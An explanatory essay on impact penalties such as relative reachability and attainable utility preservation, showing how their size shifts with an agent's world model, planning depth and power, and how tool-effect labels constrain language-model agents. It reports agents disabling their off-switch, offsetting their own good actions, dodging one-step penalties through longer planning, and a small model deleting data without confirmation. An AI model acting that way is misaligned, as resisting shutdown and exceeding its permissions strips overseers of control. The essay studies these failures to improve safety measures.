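# How impact penalties change size as an agent's world model and abilities grow

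## What an impact penalty measures, and which parts of it depend on the agent

An impact penalty is a term subtracted from an AI agent's reward that grows with how much the agent's actions change the world. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by collecting a numerical reward. The reward usually describes the task and leaves out nearly everything else, so an agent can finish the task and do a lot of damage on the way. Researchers call this damage side effects, and impact penalties are meant to reduce it. On the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher behind one of the best-known penalties, defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that the agent did not need to make to achieve its objective.

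The main proposals date from 2017 to 2020 and were tested mostly in gridworlds, which are toy worlds made of squares. Two of them, relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility preservation (AUP), measure change by what the agent could still reach or achieve. The penalty for the same action can therefore change with what the agent knows about the world, how far ahead it can plan, and what it has the means to do.

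### The vase and the omelette

In the standard example, a robot must cross a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward depends only on arrival and speed, so the robot walks straight ahead and breaks the vase. A designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but would then need others for the rug, the lamp, the cat and everything else the robot could harm.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, put a second example next to this one: a robot that has to make an omelette, which means breaking eggs. Both robots do something irreversible. The difference is that the first can get across the room without breaking anything, at the cost of a little time, while nobody makes an omelette with whole eggs. A flat ban on irreversible acts would stop both robots, however much the designer wanted the omelette. Krakovna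 and colleagues therefore put a price on impact and left the agent to weigh it against the task:

$$r(s_t, a_t) \;-\; \lambda \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s'$ is the baseline, the state with which the current state is compared. The function $d$ measures how far the current state deviates from the baseline, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is a fixed number that sets the size of the penalty for a given deviation.

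As an invented example, suppose the detour around the vase takes two extra steps, each reducing the reward by 1, while breaking the vase gives a deviation of 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 20. Breaking the vase then adds a penalty of $20 \times 0.2 = 4$ but saves only 2, so the robot goes around. If breaking the eggs also gives a deviation of 0.2 and the omelette earns a reward of 50, the robot breaks the eggs. Both results depend on a suitable $\lambda$, and choosing one is a separate problem.

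### States, actions and values

Both penalties are defined in terms of a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of an agent acting step by step. An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for each state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Impact penalties add the no-op, written $\varnothing$, which is the action of doing nothing for one step. Krakovna and colleagues give the no-op the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

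Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives $k$ steps from now by $\gamma^k$, so later rewards count for less. A reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now if $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 0.96 if $\gamma = 0.996$.

From these pieces come two quantities that run through everything below. The value $V_r(s)$ is the highest expected discounted reward the agent could collect for the reward function $r$, starting from state $s$ and acting as well as possible from there on. This is also what AUP calls attainable utility. The action value $Q_r(s,a)$ is the same quantity with the first move fixed: the agent takes action $a$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The two fit together as

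$$Q_r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,[V_r(s_{\text{next}})].$$

A robot is two steps from a charging point. Its reward function gives a reward of 1 on arrival there and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The value of the robot's position is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Stepping towards the charger is the best move, so its action value is also 0.81. The action value of doing nothing for one step is $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$.

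A value of this kind describes what a particular agent could do with the actions available to it. In practice, the agent also has to estimate the value using its world model, its own representation of which states exist and which actions lead to which states. A route missing from the model adds nothing to the estimate, even if the route exists.

### Two baselines

An impact penalty compares the present state of the world with a baseline. If the baseline is the world as it stood when the agent started, the penalty also counts changes the agent didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry human. The human eats the sushi, which counts as a loss compared with the start. The agent can prevent this loss by taking the dish off the belt, and in their experiments the agents with RR and attainable-utility penalties did so with this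 baseline.

The inaction baseline avoids penalizing the agent when the human eats the sushi. This baseline is the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing since the start, and the human eats the dish in that world too. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, credit Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein with proposing this comparison in 2017.

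The inaction baseline has its own flaw, which can be seen in another conveyor belt example. A vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. After the rescue, the real world contains a whole vase while the baseline comes to contain a broken one, and the agent is penalised for this difference at each remaining step. Once it has its reward, the agent can remove the difference by putting the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues found this behaviour with discounted RR under the inaction baseline, which scored 0 on a scale where 1 stands for the behaviour they wanted. An undiscounted version that counted only losses avoided this, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so carried no penalty.

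*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove the incentive altogether. This baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. It resets at every step, so each action is penalized only once, and doing nothing always has zero penalty. After the rescue, the vase would stay whole if the agent did nothing, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

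The stepwise baseline has its own problems. If an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still whole one step later, so comparing the two states at that moment misses the coming breakage. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulated run of no-ops from each state. A harder problem arises when an agent on its way to the shop opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase inside unless somebody shuts it. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the open door, so shutting it does not reduce the penalty for opening it and can even count as a new deviation. Krakovna told AXRP that this example had changed her mind. She had thought the stepwise baseline clearly better, but now leaned towards something closer to the original inaction baseline, with the task reward written so that the agent has no reason to undo its own success. She still considered the question open.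 Other work still uses the stepwise version, including *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), which gives the same reasons as Turner and colleagues.

Doing nothing can also be a dangerous baseline. An agent driving on a winding road would crash if it took a no-op at almost any moment. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent could spill coffee all over the car without penalty, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway.

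The agent never observes the baseline, whichever one the designer picks, because it is a world that did not happen. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agent a perfect simulator just for computing the baseline. An agent without such a simulator would have to predict the baseline from its own world model.

### Relative reachability

The designer also needs a measure of distance from the baseline. One simple measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state, but it reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so breaking one vase gets the same penalty as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this failure with a box that blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right, where it can still be moved. Either push leaves the agent on the other side of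 the box, unable to return exactly to the starting state. Both therefore get the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter path.

RR looks at every state instead of one. Its building block is the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy takes to get from $x$ to $y$. A state the agent already occupies has reachability 1, and a state it can never get to has reachability 0. With the discount $\gamma_r$ at exactly 1, distance stops mattering and only the chance of ever arriving counts. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

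$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Suppose a small world has ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and distance does not matter. If the corner push puts six of them out of reach, the penalty is 0.6, and if the push to the right puts two out of reach, it is 0.2. These figures are made up, but Krakovna and colleagues relied on the same ordering, and their RR agents took the longer path under all three baselines.

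The formula counts only losses. An agent that opens up new states gets no credit and pays no fine.

### Attainable utility preservation

AUP replaces "which states can the agent reach?" with "how well could the agent do at various goals?" The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which the agent is not asked to pursue and which serve only to measure changes in its abilities. For an action $a$ in state $s$, Turner and colleagues define

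$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\text{SCALE}(s)} \cdot \text{PENALTY}(s,a)$$

The comparison with $\varnothing$ builds the stepwise inaction baseline into the definition. The scaling term is there because the units of a reward function are arbitrary. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten makes the raw penalty ten times larger without changing the world, and dividing by a quantity that also grows tenfold cancels this. The division causes problems when the agent becomes more powerful, because the denominator also measures the agent's ability.

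For the charging robot from before, with the charger as the only auxiliary goal, a step towards the charger raises the action value from 0.729 to 0.81, a raw penalty of 0.081. Dividing by 0.729 gives a scaled penalty of about 0.11, and multiplying that by $\lambda = 0.67$, the default of Turner and colleagues, gives a deduction of about 0.07 from the robot's reward. Smashing the charger drops the action value to 0, so the raw penalty is 0.729, the scaled penalty is exactly 1, the maximum for a loss, and the deduction is the full 0.67.

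The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random, thirty at a time, and reported that as few as five were enough. Their explanation is that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, a robot that has wedged a crate into a corner is less able to achieve almost every goal that involves the crate, probably including the one the designer should have specified. This mattered to them because they expected the designer to make mistakes and correct them later, and a correction is useless if the agent has already broken what the corrected goal needs.

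AUP also differs from RR in penalizing gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues justify this with the case of an agent about to be shut down. If the agent does nothing, it is deactivated and all its auxiliary values fall to zero. If it disables the off-switch, its values are higher than in that baseline, so a penalty on losses alone does not discourage it. In their gridworld test, agents with RR or a losses-only version of AUP disabled the switch, while the agent with full AUP and rollouts left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference in their own runs under the inaction baseline, but added that penalizing gains can also interfere with changes people want.

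### Whose abilities?

Both definitions add up the options the robot has lost, even though the person who loses something when a robot breaks a vase is the vase's owner. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this with Alexander Turner in a 2021 interview on the show. Turner agreed that convenience is a big part of the reason, since the designer knows which actions the robot has and nobody knows how to write down a human's. He also gave a more principled reason, which is that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, the robot's remaining ability limits how badly things can go for them. He did not claim that this limit always holds, because a robot's abilities differ from a person's. For example, he suggested that a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute.

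*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same distinction when it contrasts its own method with AUP, which it says protects futures that are the agent's own options. An impact measure defined by what a particular agent could do is indexical. The term comes from linguistics, where "I" and "here" are indexicals because what they refer to depends on the speaker.

### The common form

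Krakovna and colleagues observed that RR and AUP share a skeleton, which they call a value-difference measure:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

The index $x$ runs over sources of value, $w_x$ is a weight, and the function $f$ turns a difference in value into a penalty term. The bracket contains the value at the baseline minus the current value, so a positive number means the agent has lost ability. For RR, each $x$ is a state, $V_x$ is the reachability of that state, the weights are all $1/|S|$, and $f(d) = \max(d, 0)$, so only losses count. For AUP, each $x$ is an auxiliary reward function and $f(d) = |d|$, so losses and gains both count.

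The formula of Turner and colleagues uses action values, but this makes only a small difference. Their auxiliary rewards depend only on the current state, so the immediate reward is the same whether the agent acts or does nothing, and it cancels in the subtraction. In a deterministic environment, the formula reduces to $\gamma$ times the sum, over the auxiliary rewards, of the absolute difference between the value after the action and the value after the no-op. RR is nearly a special case of AUP, with one auxiliary reward function per state that is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere.

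The common form makes it possible to go through the symbols and ask where each one gets its number.

| Symbol | What it is | Where its number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ | penalty weight | the designer |
| $f$ | losses only, or all changes | the designer |
| $x$ in AUP | auxiliary reward functions | the designer, possibly at random |
| $x$ and $w_x$ in RR | the states, and one over their number | the list of states, which for a learning agent is the list in its world model |
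| $s'_t$ | baseline state | a rule from the designer, and a prediction from a simulator or the agent's world model |
| $V_x$, $R(x;y)$, $Q_{R_i}$ | what the agent could reach or achieve | the agent's world model, planning and available actions |
| SCALE | the scaling term in AUP | the agent's own action values for doing nothing |

Only the top three rows stay the same when the agent changes. The values matter most because they appear in both terms of the subtraction, the baseline and the current state.

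### Three ways to become more capable

"More capable" can mean several things here. To distinguish them, suppose a cabinet is locked, one of the auxiliary goals is to have it open, and the agent currently assigns that goal a value of zero.

The agent's world model may become more complete. For example, if the agent learns that the key on the hook fits the cabinet, the value of the goal goes up even though nothing in the room has moved.

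The agent may plan further ahead. Its world model already contained the hook, the key and the lock, but opening the cabinet takes six steps and the agent searched only three. With a longer search it finds the sequence, and the value again goes up even though the room has not changed.

The agent may instead gain real power in the world. For example, it may already understand the cabinet fully but have no key until somebody gives it one. This time the room has changed, and the agent can do something it could not do before.

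In all three stories a value rises from zero to a positive number, and the penalty depends only on that number. An impact penalty is supposed to respond to real power. A better model or a longer search should make the measurement more accurate, but either can also change the penalty for an unchanged action. For example, dropping the key down a drain doesn't reduce the agent's measured ability to achieve the cabinet goal until the agent knows what the key is for.

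Published experiments already contain such differences. The relative reachability (RR) agent of Krakovna and colleagues started by treating every state as unreachable from every other, then updated reachability from the transitions it encountered. Turner and colleagues compared two agents that used the same auxiliary action values. The learner without a model disabled the off-switch, while the planner, which looked nine steps ahead in a perfect model, left it alone.

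Lindner and colleagues expect growing predictive ability to cause problems at larger scale. In a world where small causes have large effects, an agent that can predict the detailed consequences of its actions will find that almost all of them push the world far from the baseline. A high $\lambda$ then stops the agent from acting, while a low $\lambda$ may let it cause real harm that the penalty cannot distinguish from noise. They recommend improving the penalty rather than limiting the agent's predictions, since an agent must foresee side effects to avoid them. No experiment has tested whether this problem arises in a rich environment. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) judged impact measures usable only in fairly simple settings such as gridworlds, because they require fully observable states.

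The cases that follow take the three kinds of growth in turn, starting with the world model.

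## An agent that discovers new ways to reach states

RR needs a number for how easily the agent can get from each state to every other state. In their first experiments, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (*Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, 2018) computed these numbers with full knowledge of the gridworld. They noted that an agent still learning about its environment would have to approximate the penalty from what it knew so far. Their agents did this in later experiments, so the size of the penalty depended on the agent's experience.

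### How the agent learns its reach

The learning agent keeps a table with an entry $R(x;y)$ for every pair of states. At the start, each state has reachability 1 from itself and 0 from everywhere else, so according to the table the agent cannot get anywhere. Each time the agent moves from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, it makes a shortest-path update. It takes every state $x$ from which it already knows a way to $s_t$, and every state $y$ to which it already knows a way from $s_{t+1}$, and uses the new step to join the two routes. In a deterministic world this amounts to

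$$R(x;y) \leftarrow \max\big(R(x;y),\; R(x;s_t)\cdot\gamma_r\cdot R(s_{t+1};y)\big)$$

so the agent keeps the better of the old route and the new one.

Suppose a robot walks from the hall to the kitchen on one trip and from the kitchen to the pantry on another. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the entry for hall to pantry becomes $0.99^2 \approx 0.98$, although the robot has never walked the whole route at once. The entry for pantry to hall stays at 0 until the robot has walked back.

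Entries in this table can only rise, so the agent's estimate of what it can reach grows with experience. The RR penalty can still rise or fall, because it is a difference between two sets of entries. It rises when the agent discovers a route from the baseline state that the action would block, since the action now removes more options, and it falls when the agent discovers a new route from the damaged state, since the action removed fewer options than the agent had estimated. Krakovna and colleagues had their attainable-utility agents learn auxiliary values from observed transitions in the same way, so those agents' penalties also changed with experience.

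### The price of one vase

In an invented example that ignores walking distances, a robot crosses a room with five places to stand and a vase that is either intact or broken. The room has ten possible states, five of them with the vase intact. The robot breaks the vase on its way across. The stepwise baseline compares the result with the same room had the robot stood still for that step.

If the robot knows no transitions, the baseline state can reach only itself and, at most, the state the robot has just stepped into. Breaking the vase loses one state out of ten, so the penalty is 0.1. Any other unfamiliar step, such as moving left, would get the same penalty, because the robot doesn't yet know a way back from it.

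Once the robot has walked around the room with the vase intact and with it broken, it knows that it can get from any place to any other, but not from a broken state to an intact one. Breaking the vase now puts all five intact states out of reach, and the penalty is 0.5.

Then the robot discovers that it can glue the vase back together in 20 steps. Without discounting, every state is reachable again and the penalty for breaking the vase is 0. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, each intact state has reachability $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$ from the broken room. This is a loss of 0.18 on five of the ten states, so the penalty is about 0.09.

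Now suppose the robot never finds the repair, but does find a door that leads into a garden and locks behind the robot. The garden has 90 places to stand, and the robot's world model doesn't record the vase's condition for any of them. The robot can get to all 90 whether or not it has broken the vase, so breaking the vase still puts five states out of reach, but now out of 100, and the penalty is 0.05. If the world model does record the vase's condition in every state, the garden adds 180 states, 90 with the vase intact and 90 with it broken. Breaking the vase then puts 95 of the 190 states out of reach, and the penalty is back at 0.5.

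In the earlier vase example, the penalty weight was $\lambda = 20$ and a detour reduced the robot's reward by 2. The table uses the same weight.

| What the robot's world model contains | States | Average loss (RR) | Penalty at $\lambda = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| no transitions | 10 | 0.1 | 2 |
| the room | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| the room and a 20-step repair, no discounting | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| the room and a 20-step repair, $\gamma_r = 0.99$ | 10 | 0.09 | 1.8 |
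| the room and a garden, vase recorded only indoors | 100 | 0.05 | 1 |
| the room and a garden, vase recorded everywhere | 190 | 0.5 | 10 |

The robot that knows the room goes around the vase, because the 10 for breaking it is more than the 2 for the detour. After it discovers the repair, or the garden without the vase's condition, it walks straight through. The robot with no knowledge also walks straight through, since it is penalized 2 for every unfamiliar step and the detour adds more of them. The vase, the room and the owner's feelings are the same in every row.

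Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged part of this. They wrote that during training the agent incurs no penalty for cutting off states it is not aware of, so side effects would still happen. This does little harm in a gridworld, because each episode starts with the vase back in its place. A robot in a real house gets no such reset, and would learn the value of the intact states only after losing them.

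### Averages and totals

The garden lowers the penalty only because RR averages the losses over all states. The first version of the measure summed them instead. Under that version, the penalty for breaking the vase is 5 when the robot knows only the room, and it stays at 5 after the robot finds a garden that has nothing to do with the vase. But if the garden states record whether the vase is broken, the penalty jumps to 95, and a penalty weight chosen for the small model becomes nineteen times too severe. Averaging prevents this jump but dilutes the penalty when the garden is unrelated to the vase, so neither version keeps the penalty stable under both kinds of discovery.

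Averaging over states also makes the penalty for each successive piece of damage smaller, as an example from Krakovna and colleagues shows. With two vases, the four possible states are both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Breaking one vase makes two of the four states unreachable and adds 1/2 to the penalty. Breaking the other makes one more state unreachable and adds 1/4. They present this further increase as a strength, and it is an improvement on a plain reversibility penalty, which stops rising after the first vase. But with $n$ vases there are $2^n$ states, and breaking the $k$-th vase adds only $2^{-k}$ to the penalty. The tenth vase adds about 0.001, so an agent that has already done a lot of damage has almost no reason to stop.

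Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight $w_s$, perhaps learned from human feedback, since people value some states much more than others. In the garden example, a weight of 0.1 on each of the original ten states and 0 on the new ones would keep the penalty for the vase at 0.5. But the garden would then be unprotected, and someone would have to revisit the weights after every discovery that matters. For large worlds, they also suggest computing the penalty over a set of representative states, but then someone has to make the same decision when choosing the representatives. AUP avoids this form of dilution because the designer's list of auxiliary goals stays the same length whatever the agent discovers, though its scaling term introduces a different sensitivity.

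### When reach grows

So far the agent has gained routes only in its world model. Some actions also create real new possibilities. RR does not penalize these gains, while AUP penalizes them as it does losses.

Suppose the garden door will seal permanently unless the robot presses a button now. Before the robot has explored the garden, pressing the button preserves nothing in its world model, so RR and the same measure with an absolute difference both give a penalty of 0. After the robot has learned about the 90 garden states, pressing the button leaves 100 states within reach, against 10 if it does nothing. RR still gives a penalty of 0, but the absolute difference now gives $90/100 = 0.9$. This is the largest penalty for any available action, and eighteen times the penalty for smashing the vase in the garden model that records the vase only indoors.

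Neither rule penalizes the discovery itself. Both terms of the subtraction use the same updated table, so a robot that learns a route simply by moving around raises the baseline value along with the current one. *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field by Naiff and Goel (2023), counts it as a bonus of AUP that an agent preserving attainable utility has no incentive to amass power or improve itself. The button example supports the claim about power, but the claim about self-improvement also requires the agent's world model to include its own future learning. An agent whose model predicts that reading a manual will increase its abilities would be penalized more for reading it than for doing nothing. A gridworld agent with a fixed table of positions doesn't model its own learning, so it receives no penalty for learning.

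A penalty for gaining reachable states also penalizes an agent for preventing their loss. Suppose the vase is on a conveyor belt, one step from the end. If the robot does nothing, the vase breaks and five states remain within reach. If it lifts the vase off, all ten do. The absolute difference is 0.5, so the robot gets the same penalty as it would for smashing the vase. Krakovna and colleagues made the general version of this argument against symmetric distance measures, which give the same penalty for causing an irreversible event and for preventing one. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that discovers a costless way to capture carbon dioxide alongside its ordinary work. People would want it to go ahead, but an impact penalty that treats every change alike discourages it.

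The loss-only rule does not penalize the robot for rescuing the vase or pressing the button. But it also places no limit on how much power the agent gains, which is how the loss-only agents came to disable the off-switch in the gridworld tests. This matters more as an agent discovers new ways to reach more states, because none of them adds to its penalty.

The loss-only rule does prevent new options from offsetting lost ones, which a simple measure of total ability would not. Krakovna and colleagues compare RR with empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future states. They imagine an agent that destroys a sushi dish on a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place. The agent's empowerment might stay the same, so a penalty on lost empowerment could miss the destruction. RR instead compares reachability state by state. If the robot keeps the garden open and smashes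 the vase as well, its total number of reachable states goes up by 85, but RR still counts the loss of five.

### Damage that only the agent can undo

The 20-step repair also raises a more basic objection, because RR measures only how easily the agent itself can reach states. If the robot can mend the vase but its owner can't, the penalty for breaking it reflects the robot's skill, even though the owner is left with a broken vase.

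Daniel Filan raised a mild form of this problem with Krakovna on AXRP. He said somebody might object that vases can be fixed, so states with an intact vase are still reachable after the accident. Krakovna replied that this objection assumes a version of reachability that ignores time. With discounting, an intact vase that takes effort to restore is less reachable than one the robot never touched, so the robot is still penalized.

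This answers the case Filan raised, but it makes the penalty depend on how long the repair takes. In the ten-state room with $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a 20-step repair leaves a penalty of about 0.09, a 5-step repair leaves 0.025, and a single-step repair leaves 0.005. An agent that could rebuild anything quickly would therefore receive almost no penalty for breaking things. A lower discount factor would increase these penalties (at $\gamma_r = 0.9$ the 20-step repair leaves 0.44), but it would also increase the penalty for walking away from things. Krakovna and colleagues also note that their measure counts only time. If a repair takes one step but brings the agent a large negative reward, RR still counts it as a one-step repair.

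The penalty also gives the agent no reason to carry out the repair. Krakovna and colleagues saw this in the sushi gridworld, where the agent gets no reward and should leave the dish alone. In a small fraction of episodes, the agent with undiscounted RR knocked the sushi off the belt by accident while exploring. It then had no incentive to put the dish back, because the baseline state was still reachable, and the human didn't get to eat the sushi. They expected discounting to fix this too.

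People may still be unable to do what the agent can. Alexander Turner's defence of measuring the agent's own abilities partly answers this problem, since an owner who can tell the robot to mend the vase has in effect lost only the time it takes. But this depends on the robot being there, being willing, and knowing what the owner wants back. If the owner sells the robot or switches it off, the vase stays broken, and the owner's loss was 0.5 all along. The difference is small for a household robot with a tube of glue, but it grows as the agent becomes able to restore more things that people cannot.

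Donald Hobson, commenting on an essay by Stuart Armstrong, suggested a definition that would partly close it. He would call an action reversible if, within a fixed period afterwards, the robot could take another action that approximately undoes it. He added that a human might press a "reverse" button, in which case a person would decide when the robot uses its ability to undo the action.

### When two states count as the same

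A mended vase contains glue. If the robot's world model is detailed enough to represent the glue, the robot has reached only a state similar to the original. In a coarser model, it has returned to the original state. The model's level of detail therefore determines which row of the table applies.

Krakovna and colleagues propose a version of reachability for large worlds in which the agent may never get back to exactly the same state. It gives partial credit for getting close, through a distance $\delta$ between states:

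$$R_{1,\delta}(x;y) = \max_\pi \lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\delta(s^\pi_t,\,y)}\big]$$

Here $s^\pi_t$ is the agent's state after following policy $\pi$ for $t$ steps. An exact match gives a reachability of 1. If the distance between a glued vase and an untouched one is 0.1, a repair brings reachability back to $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$. If the distance is 3, the repair brings it back to only about 0.05. The formula doesn't determine this distance, so someone has to specify how different the two vases are.

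Hobson was commenting on *Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019), which is about why this is hard. It describes a robot that could save time by running through a shallow pool, but would kick a bucket of water into the pool on the way. The bucket water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water. If people care only about having a bucketful of water, the robot can reverse the kick by refilling the bucket from the pool. If the salts matter, perhaps because the water is meant for an industrial process, undoing the kick takes long and careful work. If the water is from the last bath of someone's late husband, the robot can't undo the kick at all.

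The same kick can fall under all three cases as an agent's world model becomes more detailed. Suppose the original bucket of water is present in half of the states, as the intact vase was, and $\gamma_r = 0.99$. If the agent's model records only the amount of water, the agent expects a 5-step refill and the penalty is 0.025. If the model also records salts, and restoring them takes 500 steps, the penalty is almost 0.5. If it tracks individual molecules, the penalty is the full 0.5. The better model of chemistry raises the penalty twentyfold, but the penalty would fall again if the agent became more skilled at chemistry.

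Armstrong concluded that a useful measure of impact has to include some human preferences. He added that the agent can't simply avoid the bucket as a precaution, because almost every action does irreparable harm according to some utility function, and an agent that avoided all such actions would do nothing. In the discussion below the essay, Turner replied that AUP isn't meant to judge how the world has changed. Kicking the bucket would disturb most attainable utilities, he said, so the agent would walk around it without having to reason about molecules. Armstrong answered that the robot sometimes has to kick the bucket, and that those cases can only be distinguished from the others by using human preferences.

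Krakovna thought the talk of molecules distracted from the main point, which was that a measure with no information about preferences gives the same penalty for kicking a precious bucket and a worthless one. She accepted that AUP gives the same answer across all state representations that are consistent with what people value, but a measure with no access to those values may use a representation that is not consistent with them. She proposed lowering the penalty weight when the task is urgent, such as putting out a fire at the far end of the pool, and weighting the states or auxiliary goals by how much people care about them. She suggested that the agent might infer some of those weights from the way people have already arranged the world. Armstrong agreed, since he held that low impact needs some human preferences, though not all of them. On AXRP two years later, Krakovna said she was not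 certain that learning these preferences would be easier than learning human values in general, but thought a separate impact term would at least make the agent's reward easier to interpret.

Michael Cohen, another commenter, was more hopeful about doing without preferences. He argued that for most utility functions, a new bucket with the same salt content is as good as the old one, so the penalty would roughly match the effort and resources needed to recreate the contents. Mixtures that are harder to recreate would get more protection, which fits ordinary intuition. The penalty would therefore shrink as the agent gets better at recreating the mixture.

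All these proposals assume that the representation stays fixed once someone has chosen it. Lindner and colleagues point out that an advanced system might do better by changing its own features to predict more accurately, and the designer would then have no control over how fine-grained they are. The features could also become less detailed. Suppose the garden door in the earlier example opens from both sides, and the robot's model still drops the vase's condition outdoors. The robot has walked from the room into the garden and back while the vase was intact, and has also walked into the garden while the vase was broken. The shortest-path update joins these trips. The table then implies that the robot can turn a broken vase into an intact one by going outside and coming back in, so the penalty for breaking the vase is 0. Each individual transition in the table was observed, but the model treats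 being in the garden with the vase intact and being there with it broken as the same state.

### Tool calls and declared effects

The same question arises when language-model agents call tools, which are functions that let a model read a calendar, move a file or send a message. An agent with access only to a mailbox might judge that sending an email is easy to reverse, because deleting the copy in the "sent" folder returns the mailbox to its earlier state.

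Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, have the designer, rather than the agent, decide which actions are reversible. In EffectWorld, their simulated office, the designer declares an effect for every tool. "Pure" tools only compute, "read" tools look without changing anything, "write" tools make changes that someone can correct later, and "destructive" tools delete data, reach other people or move money. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox. Before a destructive call, the agent must propose the action and wait for the user to confirm. A program replays the recorded calls against the declarations and flags violations, without any human or model as judge.

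These labels don't change as the agent's abilities improve. An agent that learns how to restore a deleted appointment from a backup still has to ask before deleting one, whereas under RR its penalty would shrink with the discovery. But somebody has to label every tool, and the label also stays the same when the agent learns that a harmless-looking "write" has a permanent effect.

The small open model Qwen3-4B needed training to respect the labels. Before this training, it made 94 deletions and sends without confirmation on familiar test tasks. Kovalenko and Redchych trained it further on example runs that followed the rules, and its success rate rose from 53% to 99% on familiar tasks and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools were not in its training. The habit of asking for confirmation carried over less well than the success rate. The model had seen the tools' names, descriptions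 and parameters in training, but not their declared effects, so it had learned to associate asking with particular tool names. Adding the effects to the tool descriptions helped only a little with unfamiliar tools.

Outside the simulated office, the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, already lets tool providers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Its specification treats these marks as hints. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 census of 98,291 registered tools by Trofimov and Novikov, who found that the marks are widely used but too coarse for an agent to predict what a given call will do.

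## A planner that sees further than the penalty does

An agent can also search further ahead with the same world model and find plans whose effects appear only after many steps. An impact penalty discourages such plans only if it measures effects that far ahead. Turner and colleagues worked out how much a penalty can miss when it compares an action with a single no-op. Their example is an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch.

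### Why acting early is cheap

The agent shuts down for good unless it disables the switch within two steps. The example has one auxiliary reward function, which gives 1 for every step the agent is on and 0 once it is off. An agent that stays on forever collects $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at $\gamma = 0.996$, the value Turner and colleagues used in their experiments. An agent that has shut down collects 0, so disabling the switch has a raw penalty of 250 compared with shutdown.

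The AUP formula instead sets disabling the switch now against doing nothing for one step. An agent that waits can still disable the switch on the next step, and its attainable utility assumes that it will. Turner and colleagues put the value of waiting at $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 249$, so

$$Q(s_1, \text{disable}) - Q(s_1, \varnothing) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 1.$$

Their figure for waiting leaves out the reward for the first step. The agent is still on during that step, so one could also count that reward, which would make the two values equal and the penalty 0.

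If the agent waits until the second step to disable the switch, doing nothing would lead straight to shutdown, and the penalty is about 250. An agent that looks one step ahead doesn't notice the shutdown until the second step, so it faces this full penalty. An agent that looks two steps ahead can disable the switch at the first step for a penalty of 1.

The benefit of staying on exceeds the one-step penalty by more when the agent discounts the future less. The benefit is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, while the penalty is 1 in both cases.

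### Inaction rollouts

Both papers remedy this with an inaction rollout. The penalty simulates the agent doing nothing from both the state after the action and the state after the no-op, then compares the outcomes. In the off-switch example, the agent that disabled the switch is still on several steps later, with a value of 250, while the agent that waited has shut down, with a value of 0. The penalty is therefore 250 at the first step as well.

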